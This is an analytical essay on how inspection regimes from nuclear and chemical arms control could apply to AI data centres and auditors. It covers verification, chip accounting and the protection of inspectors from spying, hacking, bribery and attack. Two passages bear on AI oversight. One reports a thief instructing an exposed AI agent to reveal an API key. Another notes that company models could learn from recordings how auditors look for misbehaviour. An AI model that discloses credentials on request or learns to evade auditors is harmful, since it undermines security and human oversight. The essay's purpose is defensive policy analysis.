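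The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gives plants that handle plutonium or more highly enriched uranium at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection, and most others a week. It can also make some routine inspections without notice. After discovering Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991, the agency developed the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that lets inspectors look for material a state hasn't declared. Inspectors usually have to give 24 hours' notice under the protocol, or two hours for places on a site they are already inspecting, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2021). The Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* notes that they can give less than two hours' notice in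 exceptional circumstances.

If a state asks, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) must arrange managed access, which means entry under agreed limits that protect secrets but still allow inspectors to do their check. The IAEA must also protect the state's confidential information and report its conclusions to the state, according to *Additional Protocol (AP) Basics* (2020), a fact sheet from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains US nuclear weapons. A plant can keep its most sensitive design documents on site, where inspectors may read them but not take copies away. AI companies could reasonably ask for the same rule for code.

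The safeguards agreement even limits how much time inspectors can spend. For a reactor the maximum is 50 person-days of routine inspection a year. For a plant handling plutonium or more highly enriched uranium, it is:

30 × √*E* person-days

Here *E* is the amount of nuclear material, measured in units adjusted for its sensitivity. The limit is never below 450 person-days a year. A plant with 900 units can receive up to 900 person-days a year, and one with 3,600 units can receive 1,800, so four times as much material allows only twice as much inspection. A similar formula for chips would reassure hosts that the number of inspectors couldn't increase without limit as data centres grew.

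A state's right to reject individual inspectors has caused trouble for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The state can refuse a proposed inspector or withdraw its consent later, and the agency's governing board gets involved only if repeated refusals impede inspections. In 2023 Iran barred several of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors, and the agency could object but could not send them back in.

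A state can also refuse a whole inspection. In 1993 the IAEA asked to see two North Korean sites that it suspected held evidence of undeclared plutonium. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The refusal was itself a warning to other governments.

The comparison is also awkward because an AI treaty most needs to cover the United States and China. Both are among the five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows to have nuclear weapons, and it doesn't oblige them to accept safeguards. Both have voluntarily opened some civilian sites, but the American agreement excludes activities of direct national security significance. Neither has accepted the kind of IAEA scrutiny that an AI treaty would probably require.

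### Chemical inspections and managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention applies the same rules to all its members, including the United States and China. Its inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Most commercial plants they visit get at least 48 or 120 hours' notice, depending on the chemicals.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *General Rules of Verification* let inspectors interview any member of staff, but a representative of the host state sits in and can object to questions. A state can reject a proposed inspector, but not after it has been notified of an inspection that person will join. This limit on rejections would suit AI data centres well, because it stops a host from delaying a visit by rejecting its inspectors.

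Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member state that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection of any site on the other's territory. The convention's Executive Council can block the request only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. No national of either country may join the inspection team, although the accusing state can usually send an observer.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, the host gets at least 12 hours' notice of the site before the inspectors land. It can then take up to 108 hours to provide access inside the perimeter, which makes five days in total if it uses all the time allowed. The host has to log vehicles leaving the site until the inspectors reach the perimeter and take over the logging. The inspection can last 84 hours.

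Five days is plenty of time to delete a model and its training records, though it may be too short to clean up a chemical weapons plant, which can leave traces in soil and pipes. The inspectors also have no right to search people as they leave, even if someone might be carrying the model's weights.

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets the host of an inspection protect secrets inside the site that are unrelated to chemical weapons. Several of the methods it permits would work in a data centre, but one of them could defeat the inspection.

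| What the host may do at a chemical site | What it might mean in a data centre |
|---|---|
| Remove sensitive papers from offices | Clear customers' names from desks and whiteboards |
| Cover sensitive equipment | Cover another customer's racks, if inspectors can check by other means that they are irrelevant |
| Let inspectors choose a set number of buildings | Let inspectors choose a set number of halls or racks |
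| Admit only one inspector to certain areas, in exceptional cases | Admit one specialist to the most secret hall |
| Log off computers | Hide the evidence that the inspector came to see |

A chemical plant can switch off its screens without hindering an inspection, because the inspectors are there to examine tanks and pipes. AI inspectors would need to examine the computers themselves. A treaty could let the host blank screens that display customers' data, but the host would have to keep the chips running and preserve their logs.

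If the host covers an object, the convention also requires it to make every reasonable effort to show inspectors that the object has nothing to do with the accusation, for example by lifting part of the cover. The inspectors then assess in their report how well the host cooperated. An AI treaty should copy both rules, because a host could otherwise use managed access to refuse inspection while appearing to cooperate.

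No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection in the nearly thirty years since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect. The US law that implements the convention lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, and forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country for analysis. The United States would probably want similar exceptions in an AI treaty, and every other member would want them too.

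### The three sets of terms

| | INF plant monitoring | Nuclear safeguards | Chemical inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | None for checks at the gate; at least 16 hours for most short visits elsewhere | 24 hours or a week for most routine visits; sometimes two hours or none | 48 or 120 hours for most commercial plants; 12 hours before a challenge team lands |
| Areas open | Perimeter and exits | Agreed points in declared plants; other locations under the Additional Protocol | Declared plants; any site under a challenge, with managed access |
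| Rejecting individuals | Within 20 days of receiving the list; later for misconduct or a criminal record | At any time | Within 30 days of acknowledging the list, or later with 30 days' delay; not after notice of an inspection |
| Privileges and immunities | Close to a diplomat's, with inviolable homes and papers | Freedom from arrest on missions, and inviolable papers | Close to a diplomat's; also protects samples and approved equipment |
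| Inspectors' duties | Keep findings secret unless their own government agrees; don't interfere with work | Protect secrets; don't operate the plant | Stay within the mandate; use the least intrusive method that works |

The INF inspectors were the only ones who answered to a rival government and the only ones with no right to enter the plants they monitored. At a data centre, a rival government's inspectors could similarly stay at the perimeter and watch deliveries, while staff of an international body checked the chips inside.

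Immunities protect inspectors from arrest on invented charges, but they also protect an inspector who steals a secret. The host country can expel the inspector but usually can't prosecute unless the inspector's government or organisation waives the immunity. A government that had ordered the theft would be unlikely to do so.

### Private owners and foreign soil

Most AI data centres belong to companies, so a government that signs a treaty also needs a domestic law to give inspectors access. Governments have required private companies to admit inspectors before. Hercules was a private company, as are the owners of most chemical plants.

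An American nuclear rule, *§ 75.42 Inspections*, requires licensed companies to admit the IAEA at all reasonable times. The company can have someone accompany the inspectors, as long as this doesn't delay them. In 1998, the United States passed a law to implement the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the Bureau of Export Administration's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* then proposed detailed requirements for companies to report their activities and provide access. If an owner refuses consent, officials generally need a warrant, as they would for a domestic inspection.

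International inspectors have immunity, so a company can't easily sue one who leaks its secrets. The 1998 law also lets the company seek compensation from the US government instead. AI companies would surely want the same protection. The government could then owe enormous sums if an inspector leaked the weights of a leading model, which would give it a good reason to keep inspectors away from the weights.

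Many data centres serve customers in one country from buildings in another. Much of the equipment covered by the INF Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union was also in other countries. *Implementing the INF-Treaty* explains that inspections there required those countries' consent. Similarly, if an American company trained models in the United Arab Emirates, a treaty between the United States and China would need an agreement with the Emirates to allow inspections there. Negotiators should get that agreement before the treaty takes effect. Otherwise a company could move its chips to a country that inspectors can't enter.

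### What past treaties suggest about remote monitoring

*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari), published by Uppsala University in June 2026, uses a database of 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 treaties dating from 1959 to 2015. It compares treaties in which states inspect each other with treaties that use inspectors from an international institution.

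Treaties between two countries relied on mutual inspection 95% of the time and on institutional inspectors 4.9% of the time. Treaties with more members used institutional inspectors 47.4% of the time. The difference makes sense because a hundred countries can't easily arrange to inspect one another, and a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated.

Institutional inspectors also used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states did when inspecting each other. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point to the IAEA's permanent cameras and seals, and to the worldwide network of 337 facilities used to detect nuclear tests. They conclude that an AI treaty should rely mainly on continuous remote monitoring, with on-site inspections as a backup.

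The finding shows what treaties have used but doesn't establish what worked best. The IAEA watches the same reactors for decades, so permanent cameras there are worth the money, whereas INF Treaty inspectors made short visits to many missile bases. Rival superpowers also have their own satellites and may not need a shared system. The remote equipment in these examples measures physical things such as radiation or ground vibrations, and nobody has an equally reliable instrument for detecting forbidden AI training.

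Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new organisation that would collect data on electricity, chip exports and cloud computing. Unusual readings would automatically trigger an inspection, so no government would have to accuse another. That would address the main weakness of challenge inspections for chemical weapons, which is that states are reluctant to request them, especially if the suspect has a powerful ally. But the sensors would need to produce very few false alarms. If a country had 500 monitored sites and each produced one false alarm a year, inspectors would have to make 500 unnecessary visits there each year.

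They also expect trouble hiring inspectors. Inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn $80,000–130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000–3 million. An AI inspectorate could pay more, at least for a few specialists, and the people who count chips wouldn't need such high salaries. Three hundred inspectors on $500,000 each would cost $150 million a year, about the 2025 price of 4,800 H100 chips. That is a lot for an international organisation but very little for the industry it would inspect.

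### What the AI proposals ask for

The most detailed proposal for foreign inspectors is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit, published in November 2025. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a limit slightly below what some leading models of 2025 had used. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from both the American and the Chinese inspectors physically present at the site.

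Under the proposed treaty, countries would have to declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, and inspectors might be entitled to reach each one from an international airport within 12 hours. Inspectors would have continuing access to check what the chips were doing, but couldn't take storage devices or data away. The two countries would also embed auditors in selected research organisations that could be hiding forbidden work. At military or intelligence sites, foreign inspectors might get less physical access and rely more on automated checks. That would make the treaty easier to sign, but a government could hide a forbidden project most easily at those sites.

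Challenge inspections are the weakest part of the draft. An Executive Council has to approve each one by consensus, and its first members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own data centres. Under the chemical convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council object. The draft does require the host to grant access within 24 hours, much faster than under the chemical convention, and it lets officials search people as well as vehicles leaving the site.

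The draft also limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each country, unless the council changes the number. Under this limit, inspectors could follow up only 4% of the alarms in the country with 500 sites and 500 false alarms. A treaty that combined automatic triggers with such a quota would need a way to dismiss most alarms without a visit, such as a video call from the server hall.

In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford-led group including Harack and Trager judged that countries could not yet verify rules about the computations in each other's data centres, but might be able to after about five years of serious effort. The group deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, including that companies would be able to train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency.

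One proposed scheme would put special verification hardware in data centres and build a separate data centre that all parties had checked and trusted. Software in the trusted centre could examine a country's records and release only the result, such as whether a training run had stayed within the limit. Inspectors would then need to see fewer secrets, but they would still have to check the trusted centre and make sure the records sent to it were complete.

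Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency that would begin with model evaluations and shared safety rules, then monitor compliance, and hold trial audits and inspections of data centres only in its fifth phase. Countries that didn't meet its standards couldn't import the most advanced chips. This could be a strong incentive, because many steps in making those chips depend on just one to three companies. It would have less effect on the United States, whose companies design most of the chips, or on China, which is developing its own.

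### Counting chips and seeing computations

The comparison with arms control works best for equipment. Like missiles, AI chips come from a small number of factories, and inspectors can count them. Older arms control regimes would be a good guide for a treaty that limited only the number of chips at each site.

Inspection at the Votkinsk gate worked because a missile more than 16 metres long had to leave by road or rail, whereas a trained model can be sent out through a cable. Inspectors at a data centre also could not tell what the chips were computing by watching the gate or looking at the racks. Harack and colleagues identify this as the main reason rules about computation are so hard to verify.

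Inspectors could partly solve this problem by accounting for chip-hours as nuclear inspectors account for plutonium, comparing the hours available with those the operator can explain. Suppose a site has 100,000 H100s, which provide 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the operator can't account for 2%, 1.44 million chip-hours are unexplained. At 40% of its top speed, an H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so the unexplained hours would be enough for a training run of about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, twice the limit in the draft treaty. To rule out even one forbidden run a month, inspectors would need the operator to account for at least 99% of the chip-hours.

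Nuclear inspectors face much the same problem. If a plant separates eight tonnes of plutonium a year and measurements are accurate to 1%, inspectors can't rule out a loss of 80 kilograms, and the IAEA treats eight kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb. The IAEA uses cameras and seals to make up for the uncertainty. Footage in which nobody removes plutonium is good evidence that it is still there. AI inspectors could use cameras and seals too, but footage of a chip doesn't show what program is running on it.

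Even complete records of past training wouldn't show whether an existing model is doing forbidden research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that this is much harder to check than whether anyone is training a new model. Training and research could take place on the same chips, and the research might look like ordinary programming. A treaty that limits only training will therefore prevent less as models get better at research.

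The rules would also become outdated quickly. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that the chemical convention's procedures from 1997 still largely work, while AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. The draft treaty would let the head of its technical body change the training limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. That is fast for a treaty, though the new limits would be useful only if inspectors could check whether hosts obeyed them.

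### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China have announced no agreement to inspect each other's data centres. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. After a summit in September 2026, the American side announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents. Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI again in November, and Trump said they had agreed that some joint guardrails were needed, but gave no details. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions made with AI, though no written statement released after the talks included this.

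None of these commitments is known to give inspectors a right of entry. An incident channel could still help, because one government could use it to ask about a suspicious event without making a formal accusation. The other could respond with records or, if it chose, an invitation to visit.

The two countries could also try an inspection before agreeing on any limits. Many governments held practice inspections at their own chemical plants while negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention. For AI, each country could offer an ordinary commercial data centre with older chips and no military customers. A visiting team would get two days to count the chips and test the rules for managed access.

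In a trial inspection, the host should hide something, such as 20 undeclared servers, and give a neutral observer a sealed note of their location. If the visiting inspectors missed them, both governments would learn that the method wasn't ready, without either having cheated on a treaty.

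## Protecting auditors and sites from hostile interference

Inspectors who search a data centre well enough to find 20 hidden servers could also steal from it, and someone else could steal what they learn. A host may want to keep auditors away from a problem, while criminals and foreign governments may see auditors as a way to reach a model. The government that sends inspectors may tell them to spy. In a war, either side may threaten inspectors or hold them hostage. All of this has happened in other fields involving inspectors or observers. Hackers have already attacked METR.

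### Hosts that watch or obstruct auditors

In September 1991 UN inspectors in Baghdad found documents about Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme and refused to hand them back. Iraqi forces held the inspectors in a car park for four days. An AI company is unlikely to detain auditors, but it can hinder them more discreetly by watching them work.

Most AI companies record employees' screens and keystrokes, partly to produce training data, according to AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026). If the recording software also runs on an auditor's company laptop, a manager could see which logs the auditor is reading and alter others before the auditor reaches them. The company's models could also learn from the recordings how auditors look for misbehaviour. An access agreement should therefore bar the company from showing auditors' screens to managers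 or using them as training data. The company still needs to log what auditors open and copy so that it can detect theft, but it can restrict that log to a security team not involved in the work under audit.

Hosts can also exploit an auditor's mistake. In May 2025 two IAEA inspectors at Iran's Fordow enrichment plant took a few pages of a design document back to Vienna instead of leaving them in the agency's working area at the plant, as they should have. The agency returned the pages 12 days after the inspection. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the pages contained nothing that compromised the plant's security, but Iran later withdrew its approval of both inspectors.

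A company could use a harmless slip, such as a notebook left in a bag, as an excuse to remove an auditor. To prevent this, the contract can set a proportionate response to these slips, such as returning the item and recording what happened.

### Hackers and bribes

In March 2026 a thief stole one of METR's API keys, which work like passwords and let software use an AI company's models. A METR researcher had been running AI agents on a personal cloud server behind a login page. AI had written the software, and a fault in it silently turned off the login, so anyone on the internet could use the agents for several days. The thief told an agent to reveal the key. According to METR (2026), the thief then used about $600,000 in credits on public models over three weeks.

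METR was slow to notice the theft because its tests normally use a lot of computing and produce strange errors. The AI company had also given it the credits for free, so METR received no bill that would have shown the extra use. If the thief spent the credits at a steady rate, they used almost $29,000 worth a day, and an alert set at $5,000 a day would have gone off within about four hours. METR has since added spending alerts where it can. The damage was limited because the researcher had no access to unreleased models or companies' secrets.

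In May someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it. The hackers appeared to want money and may have been looking for access to the most advanced models. They used AI agents to search for weak points, tried to log in with stolen passwords and sent staff phishing messages. METR shut down nearly all its public services and cut its own staff off from sensitive data while it worked out how far the attack had gone.

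Around the same time, METR's public website for viewing transcripts had a flaw that could have exposed unpublished data, including some from private models that should never have been in the site's database. The hackers probed the site in passing, but there is no sign that they found the flaw. An independent researcher found and reported it, and METR paid them a reward. METR believes that neither incident exposed anything sensitive, though in the second case that was partly luck.

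Criminals can also pay someone who already has access. In 2025, criminals bribed overseas customer-support workers for the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase to copy customers' details, then demanded $20 million from the company to keep quiet. Embedded auditors are in a similar position, because they can see data worth far more than their salaries. Vetting reduces this risk, but auditors also need someone they can call without fear of losing their jobs if a stranger offers them money or threatens their families.

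Foreign governments can send intelligence officers to target inspectors. In April 2018 four officers from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, parked a car full of electronic equipment beside the headquarters of the chemical weapons inspectorate, the OPCW. Dutch authorities said the equipment was for breaking into the OPCW's network, according to Arms Control Today's *Russia Charged With OPCW Hacking Attempt*. The OPCW was then checking what substance had been used to poison the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England, an attack that Britain blamed on Russia.

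Dutch military intelligence stopped the operation with British help, and the Netherlands expelled the four men. The Moscow Times (2018) reported that they had planned to go next to a laboratory in Spiez, Switzerland, that analyses samples for the OPCW. The officers were targeting both the inspectors' offices and the specialists the inspectors relied on, so an AI auditor who sends evidence to an outside expert should check that the expert's security is as good as the auditor's own.

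### Inspectors who spied on Iraq

After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) searched Iraq for banned weapons. In one operation known to its leaders, inspectors used scanners to intercept radio messages between Iraqi units that were hiding evidence. According to TIME, Scott Ritter, a leading inspector, had persuaded Israel's intelligence agency to supply the scanners, which inspectors carried in backpacks. By the end of 1997, UNSCOM's leaders thought this was becoming too dangerous, because an Iraqi search would have exposed the inspectors carrying the scanners.

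The United States also ran its own operation, in which American technicians who installed and operated equipment for UNSCOM hid antennas in it to intercept messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. Gellman reported in 1999 that the antennas were part of the remote camera system. Arms Control Today's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* describes the operation as unrelated to UNSCOM's job and done without its knowledge. A White House spokesman acknowledged that the United States had gathered intelligence but said all of it was to support UNSCOM, according to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*.

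The first operation is easier to defend because it at least concerned the weapons. But both gave Iraq evidence for its claim that the inspectors were spies. Iraq had already shut the inspectors out after American and British bombing in December 1998, and they didn't return until November 2002. By then the Security Council had replaced UNSCOM with a body whose staff worked for the UN rather than being on loan from governments. An international AI inspectorate could adopt the same staffing rule from the start.

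The American antennas also suggest that hosts should worry at least as much about equipment as about inspectors, since a camera above a rack can stay for years and an inspector may see the rack for only a few minutes. Lawfare warns that someone who can walk into a shared data centre can plant a device or alter the hardware, and that foreign adversaries want the model weights stored there.

To guard against hidden transmitters, the inspecting side can bring ten identical devices and let the host choose five at random to take apart. If one device contained a transmitter, the host would have a 50% chance of picking it. If two did, the chance of picking at least one would be 78%. A government that wanted long-term access might not risk being caught.

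AI Frontiers argues that letting American and Chinese inspectors into each other's companies would reveal little that spies can't already get, since employees change jobs, publish research and discuss breakthroughs on Slack. That may be true of general ideas, but the argument is less convincing for model weights, which companies can guard more closely. The proposal would give inspectors read-only access, which would stop them sabotaging a training run but not memorising or photographing the code.

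### Nuclear inspectors in Iran

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025. The IAEA stopped its field work for safety reasons, with Iran's agreement, but its inspectors remained in Tehran throughout the 12-day war, according to Iran International. Iranian politicians accused the agency of passing Israel information that helped it aim its attacks. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, received death threats.

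On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The remaining inspectors soon left for Armenia by road. The agency chose that route to attract less attention, and Iranian authorities helped arrange it, according to Daily Excelsior's *IAEA team officially exits Iran, embarks to Vienna headquarters amid safety concerns*. Iran isn't known to have detained any of them, though in 2019 it briefly stopped an IAEA inspector from leaving, saying she had set off an explosives alarm at the Natanz enrichment plant.

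Iran and the IAEA agreed on new inspection procedures in September 2025, but Iran cancelled the agreement in November. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and the IAEA stopped work a second time. Its inspectors have since returned to the Bushehr nuclear power plant but not to the bombed sites.

On 15 November 2026 Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, ruled out access to those sites until the war is definitively over. He also suggested that the agency probably wanted to find out how well American weapons had worked, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). Whatever Iran's real motive, an attacker would learn from an inspector's report on a bombed building what was still standing. The host of a damaged data centre would have the same worry, which the inspectors could ease by giving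 their findings first to a small group from neutral countries.

Some governments have blamed the lack of inspections on the danger to inspectors. According to The Jerusalem Post, Grossi rejected this explanation in September, pointing out that inspectors had kept working in Ukraine, a worse war zone. An inspectorate should decide for itself when a site is too dangerous, because a host that doesn't want inspectors can always cite some risk.

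Because of its long absence, the agency no longer knows where Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% is. IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) estimates that the stock was 440.9 kilograms in June 2025, which could be enough for up to ten weapons if enriched further.

### Violence and the laws against it

Inspectors in ordinary jobs face danger too. In June 2000 the owner of a sausage factory in San Leandro, California, shot dead two federal meat inspectors and a state inspector who had come to check whether the factory was breaking the rules. A fourth inspector escaped. The factory's security cameras recorded the shootings, and a jury convicted the owner of murder.

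Fisheries observers may be more exposed because they work alone among the people they monitor, sometimes weeks from land. The American observer Keith Davis disappeared from a ship in the eastern Pacific in September 2015 while monitoring the transfer of tuna between vessels, and nobody has established what happened to him.

US federal law protects both groups, but in different ways.

| Who | Usual employer | What federal law forbids | Maximum prison term |
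|---|---|---|---|
| Meat inspectors | The US government | Forcible assault, intimidation or interference | Three years under the meat inspection law, or ten with a weapon; up to 20 for injury or use of a weapon under the general law on assaulting federal staff |
| Fisheries observers | Private contractors | The same, plus bribery and sexual harassment | Six months; ten years if the offender uses a weapon, injures the observer or puts them in fear of injury |
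| Embedded AI auditors | Private organisations | No specific offence | Depends mostly on state law |

The fisheries law is the better model for AI. It protects observers because of the work they do, even when a private company pays them, and it outlaws bribery and intimidation as well as violence. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, it could add a similar clause for the auditors the bill would require. At present, the law protecting federal staff might cover a private auditor who is assisting a federal official, but probably not one doing ordinary work at Anthropic.

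A criminal trial comes long after the attack, so some regulators also deter threats by halting the host's operations. The Food Safety and Inspection Service can close a plant without notice if someone there threatens an inspector. In the western and central Pacific, a tuna boat whose observer goes missing must stop fishing and search for at least 72 hours. An AI agreement could similarly require a company whose staff threaten an auditor to pause the work under audit until the auditor's employer is satisfied that the auditor can safely return.

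### Whether inspectors deter attacks

Foreign inspectors in a data centre might act as an unarmed tripwire, since anyone who attacked the building would risk killing them. Strategists call the small American garrison in West Berlin during the Cold War a tripwire because it could not have stopped a Soviet invasion, but killing its soldiers would probably have brought the United States into a war.

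The idea matters for AI because governments might try to sabotage a rival's most advanced projects. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), a September entry in a database of AI incidents, says an American think tank's report suggested strikes to prevent China from being the first to build AI that matches people at most tasks. An AI wrote the summary, so it may not describe the report accurately.

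Iran's Bushehr nuclear plant is one of the few places that have tested the tripwire argument, that the presence of foreign staff deters attacks. Russia helped to build the plant and has had hundreds of people working there. In 2025 President Vladimir Putin spoke of an understanding with Israel that they would be safe, according to The Insider's *Russia evacuates some staff from Iran’s Bushehr nuclear plant*. Israel bombed several other nuclear sites that June but not the Bushehr reactor. This supports the tripwire argument, but bombing a working reactor could also spread radiation around the Gulf, which is a good reason to avoid it whoever is inside.

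The Russian staff at Bushehr gave the plant less protection in 2026. Iran reported attacks on the site four times between 4 March and 27 April, and satellite images showed damage to a structure about 350 metres from the reactor. Russia told Israel that repeated strikes near Russian staff were unacceptable, The Jerusalem Post reported. It also began evacuating them, and by 13 April only 20 remained at the plant, according to Ahram Online's *Almost all Russian staff pulled from Iran's Bushehr nuclear plant* (2026). A government that evacuates its staff when an attack becomes likely removes the deterrent just when the host needs it.

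The IAEA has kept staff at the Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine since September 2022. Drone attacks and shelling around the plant have continued, and in December 2024 a drone hit one of the agency's vehicles. The staff can report damage first-hand, which makes it harder for either side to invent an attack or deny one. But they have rarely said who was responsible, so an attacker has less reason to fear them as witnesses.

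In Bosnia, the presence of foreigners did seem to stop an attack. After NATO air strikes in May 1995, Bosnian Serb forces seized more than 300 UN peacekeepers and observers and chained some of them to likely targets. NATO stopped bombing because it didn't want to kill the captives, which is how a tripwire is supposed to work. A host under threat might therefore refuse to let AI inspectors leave.

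### What would tip the balance

Inspectors are most likely to deter an attack that would obviously kill them, such as a missile strike. They are less likely to deter a cyberattack that corrupts a training run, because it harms nobody in the building. The attacker also has to know that inspectors are there, which favours a permanent team over occasional visits. Once a permanent team has left, everyone can see that the site has lost this protection.

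The inspectors' nationality also matters. Chinese inspectors in Texas might make a Chinese missile strike less likely, but they would do little to deter a terrorist who hates both governments, and China could call them home before a strike. Inspectors from many countries might deter a wider range of attackers, though each government would have fewer citizens at risk and perhaps less reason to retaliate.

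Whether inspectors do more good than harm may depend most on how close they get to the model weights. Suppose a data centre worth $10 billion has a 2% chance each year of being destroyed in an attack, and inspectors reduce that to 1.5%. This saves the owner an average of $50 million a year. If the inspectors also add a 1% yearly chance that somebody steals weights worth $10 billion, that costs the owner an average of $100 million a year. Keeping them away from the weights might reduce the added chance to 0.1%, which would lower that cost to $10 million and make their presence worthwhile. These numbers are invented, and they leave out the danger to the inspectors.

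The tripwire argument hardly applies to METR's team at Anthropic. The six auditors work in an ordinary office in San Francisco, and their presence would add little to the consequences a foreign government would already face for attacking the city. They might discourage an employee from sabotaging a model, since they could notice it, but they also give thieves six more people to target.

Data centres can become military targets. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones directly hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another strike damaged one nearby in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage, power loss and, in some cases, water damage from firefighting, according to The Indian Express' *Iran strikes AWS infra*. A second drone incident disrupted the Bahrain site later that month. In July Iran claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main Bahrain hub with cruise missiles, according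 to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). Amazon's data centres in both countries were still offline in September, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026).

No foreign inspectors are known to have been stationed at these sites, so it is unclear whether their presence would have prevented the attacks. But Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it chose the sites because they supported American military and intelligence networks, according to The Free Press Journal's *Iran Hits Amazon Web Services Building In Bahrain*. American inspectors at a Gulf data centre could also make it a target, and a drone strike would endanger them as much as everyone else there. It would therefore be unwise to put inspectors in a data centre mainly to protect it.

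### Protective measures and their costs

The simplest protection is to give auditors fewer credentials, because a thief can't take access the auditor doesn't have. *How we protect confidential information* (METR, 2026) describes how METR's evaluation platform shows researchers transcripts only from models they are cleared to see. Keys can also expire when a task ends. The drawback is that auditors who have to ask for each file work slowly, and their requests reveal what they suspect. A sensible compromise is to give them broad access to ordinary records and restrict only what would do the most damage if stolen, such as model weights and versions of models without safeguards.

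Auditors should work only on devices the host owns. The March theft from METR depended on a researcher's personal server, and a strict rule against keeping keys on personal machines would have prevented it. But the host can spy on its own devices and take them back. It may also need weeks to approve the auditors' software, so the two sides should agree on a standard set of tools before the auditors arrive.

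Auditing organisations can also separate their clients, with different staff and accounts for each, so that a hacker who breaks into one account learns about only one company. However, auditors who discover a way past one company's monitoring may then be unable to tell colleagues to try it at another. Contracts could let them share a general description of the weakness once the first company has had time to fix it. The separation should also cover backups and shared databases, since METR's May flaw involved sensitive data that had ended up in the wrong place.

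Two people should work together on the riskiest tasks. American nuclear forces never leave one person alone with a nuclear weapon. In an AI company, the same rule could cover opening a server or handling weights. Six auditors could do only three people's work if the rule applied to every task, but they would lose only about half a person's time if it applied to a tenth of them. The pair should work for different organisations, and in a treaty inspection for different governments, because two technicians with the same orders could have installed the antennas in Iraq just as easily as one. Using a host employee as the second person would be cheaper, but staff might be less frank with the auditors in front of a colleague.

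An emergency plan must state who can order a withdrawal. The auditors' employer should be able to order one without asking the host, and each auditor should be free to leave without explaining first. The plan also needs a route out, a meeting place and a way to cancel every login within minutes. Before leaving, the team should store cryptographic hashes of the latest logs outside the site, but only if there is time to do so safely.

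Withdrawal stops the audit, so the agreement should also say how it resumes. Iran and the IAEA tried to negotiate terms for resuming inspections after the bombing and failed. The agreement should set these terms in peacetime. For example, it could require the host to report what survived within 14 days of the fighting stopping and to admit inspectors within 30 days. The host could still break those promises, but it couldn't claim that the agreement didn't cover the situation.

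Some monitoring can continue after people leave. Satellite images let the IAEA see damaged buildings and regular traffic near the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium, but not what was inside the tunnels. Cameras and power meters at a data centre could report more, but they would have to be installed beforehand, and every device gives hackers another possible way in. Cankaya warns in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that people easily underestimate how good great powers are at hacking. Data diodes that both sides can inspect would reduce the risk of hacking.

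Nobody could visit to check these instruments either. In a month without inspectors, a site with 100,000 H100 chips could perform about 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the draft treaty's limit for a training run. If a treaty required the operator to shut down the chips whenever inspectors left, a rival could stop a country's AI work by threatening a few inspectors. It would be safer to let approved work continue while the remote instruments keep running, and require a shutdown only if the instruments fail too.
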